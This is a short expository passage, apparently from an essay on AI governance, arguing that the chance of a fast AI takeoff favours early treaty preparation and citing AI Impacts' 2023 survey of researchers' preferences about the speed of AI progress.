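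Takeoff speed affects how long governments can wait before making these preparations. If takeoff lasted ten years, they could wait for clear signs of danger before negotiating. If it lasted six months, those signs might appear in the second month, and few treaties go from first proposal to working inspections in the four months that would remain. The possibility of a fast takeoff therefore strengthens the case for early preparation, even for people who think it unlikely.

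In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of AI researchers preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. Grace and colleagues had told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of falling behind a rival can't explain the split. Even under that assumption, only 5% chose "much slower", the answer closest to a pause.
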